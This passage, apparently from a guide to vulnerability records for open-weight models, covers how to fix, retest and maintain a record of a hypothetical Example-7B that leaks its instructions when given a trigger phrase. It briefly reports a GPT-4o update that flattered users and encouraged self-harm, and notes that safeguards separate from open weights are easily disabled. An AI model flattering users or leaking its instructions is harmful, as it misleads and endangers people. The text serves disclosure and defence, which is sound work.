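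Remaking the quantised copies is the quickest way to make progress. They made up 27 of the 60 models in the finder's random sample, so there may be around 190 among the 430. A few accounts publish many of these copies and could remake most of them in a day or two. If an account doesn't respond, someone else can publish a repaired copy and ask the hub to link to it from the old page.

Application controls, such as a filter for the trigger phrase, can protect people while they wait for a fix. Casper and colleagues point out that users can easily disable any safeguard that is separate from an open-weight model. This weakness matters less for Example-7B's leak than for a jailbreak, because the company running the application wants the filter to work. However, the application still contains the flawed weights, and every other application that uses them needs its own controls.

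The last resort is to restrict or remove the repository. A hub can require people to request access, which gives it a chance to show them the warning, or it can delete the files. Deletion makes sense for a model built to steal passwords. Deleting Example-7B would do little about the copies already in use, and it could make the record harder to use, because people could no longer compare their files with the originals or read the warning on the page. ExampleLab would do better to leave the page up with the notice, the digests and a link to the new version.

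### Why ExampleLab can't enforce a repair

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone who used the service. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

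An open-weight developer also can't see who is using its model. A company that serves a closed model can monitor requests and contact its customers, but ExampleLab knows only what people choose to publish. Many open models pass through several groups in different countries, each of which makes changes, so it may be unclear who is responsible for a fault.

Several tools that would help don't work well enough yet. One is the watermark, a hidden mark in a model's weights or behaviour that identifies where it came from. A durable watermark could show that a service was running a copy of Example-7B, even if the service had renamed it. But people routinely change open models by quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (removing some of the weights), and according to Casper and colleagues, many current watermarks can become undetectable after these changes.

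They also want tools that can work out the ancestry of every model on a hub. With current methods, mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive each day. Testing thousands of models for safety is also hard, because their designs differ and the tests use a lot of computing power. A cryptographic proof of how someone trained a model could let a publisher show that her fine-tune started from ExampleLab's repaired weights, but producing one for a large model currently takes far too much computation.

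Developers report little work on these problems. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025. None of them mentioned methods for tracing a model's origin or for making safety training harder to undo, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss reported tests of what happens when someone deliberately fine-tunes the model to be harmful. (Some developers may have done such work without publishing it.)

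### When to test again

The weights behind a given digest never change, so the finder would learn nothing from repeating the same test on them every month. She should test again when something else changes:

- ExampleLab or another publisher uploads new files. The old result stays in the record under the old commit.
- An untested descendant becomes popular.
- A widely used inference program changes its default settings or the way it applies chat templates.
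- Someone finds another phrase that causes the leak. Every model listed as "not detected" then goes back to "under investigation" until she has tried the new phrase.

The search for derived versions needs a schedule, because people keep making new ones. Searching once a month seems reasonable for the first six months, and less often after that if few new models appear.

Scanner results also go out of date. In August 2026, *ScanMe / Models*, Palo Alto Networks' Insights DB entry for a repository of test files, still dated the last scan to November 2024. The files may not have changed since, but Protect AI launched four new kinds of check between October 2024 and April 2025, and that scan may not include all of them. A record should therefore include the date of the last test and the version of the test used.

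### Who looks after the record

The finder will eventually change jobs or lose interest, and she may be the only person who has the trigger phrase and the full results. She should name a successor in the record and give a coordinator such as CERT/CC a copy of the test package, the digests and the list of descendants. If the vulnerability has a CVE identifier, the CNA that issued it remains responsible for the CVE record. If that CNA closes, the organisation that supervises it can look for a replacement. An entry that nobody maintains should carry the date of its last update, so that readers don't take a lack of recent changes as good news.

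Catalogues can move too. In May 2025 *ScanMe / Models* was on Protect AI's website, but by August 2026 Palo Alto Networks was publishing entries for the same repository at a new address. Citations of the old address would then work only if it redirected. A record is safer if it includes the package URL, digests and identifier in its own text instead of relying on links for them.

Disputes are easier to settle if the record separates facts from judgements. Suppose ExampleLab replies that it measured a leak rate of 2%, not 62%. Someone else can run the test package on files whose digests match the record and find out which setting explains the difference. If ExampleLab accepts the 62% but denies that a leak of instructions is a vulnerability, more testing won't help. The editor should then mark the record as disputed and include ExampleLab's reasons. Insights DB lets people challenge a result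 from a model's entry, and the makers of the harmless YOLO fine-tunes could use this feature.

Corrections also have to reach everyone who copied the original claim. The collection of malicious files that Ali and Case used included a model for judging the mood of tweets. They found no malicious code in it, and DITTO independently reached the same conclusion. If the collection had a public record for each file, Ali and Case could have corrected the entry and spared the second team from repeating the check.

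Duplicates will be common because people will find the leak in different descendants and give it different names. If someone reports that LegalHelper 3.0 reveals its instructions, the editor can run the original finder's test on LegalHelper and the new reporter's test on Example-7B. If the same phrase works on both, and LegalHelper got its weights from Example-7B, the reports almost certainly describe one flaw. The editor should then keep the older identifier and either list the newer one as an alias or mark it as a rejected duplicate that points to the older one. Totals need the same care, because many of the 352,000 issues in Insights DB, about seven per model, are probably repeated instances of the same few kinds.

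If a record turns out to be wrong, the editor should mark it as withdrawn and give the reason, but keep the page and never reuse the identifier. Otherwise someone who finds the identifier in an old report can't tell whether the record was wrong or the link is broken. If ExampleLab withdraws the model, the record should stay active, because people will still have copies of the weights.
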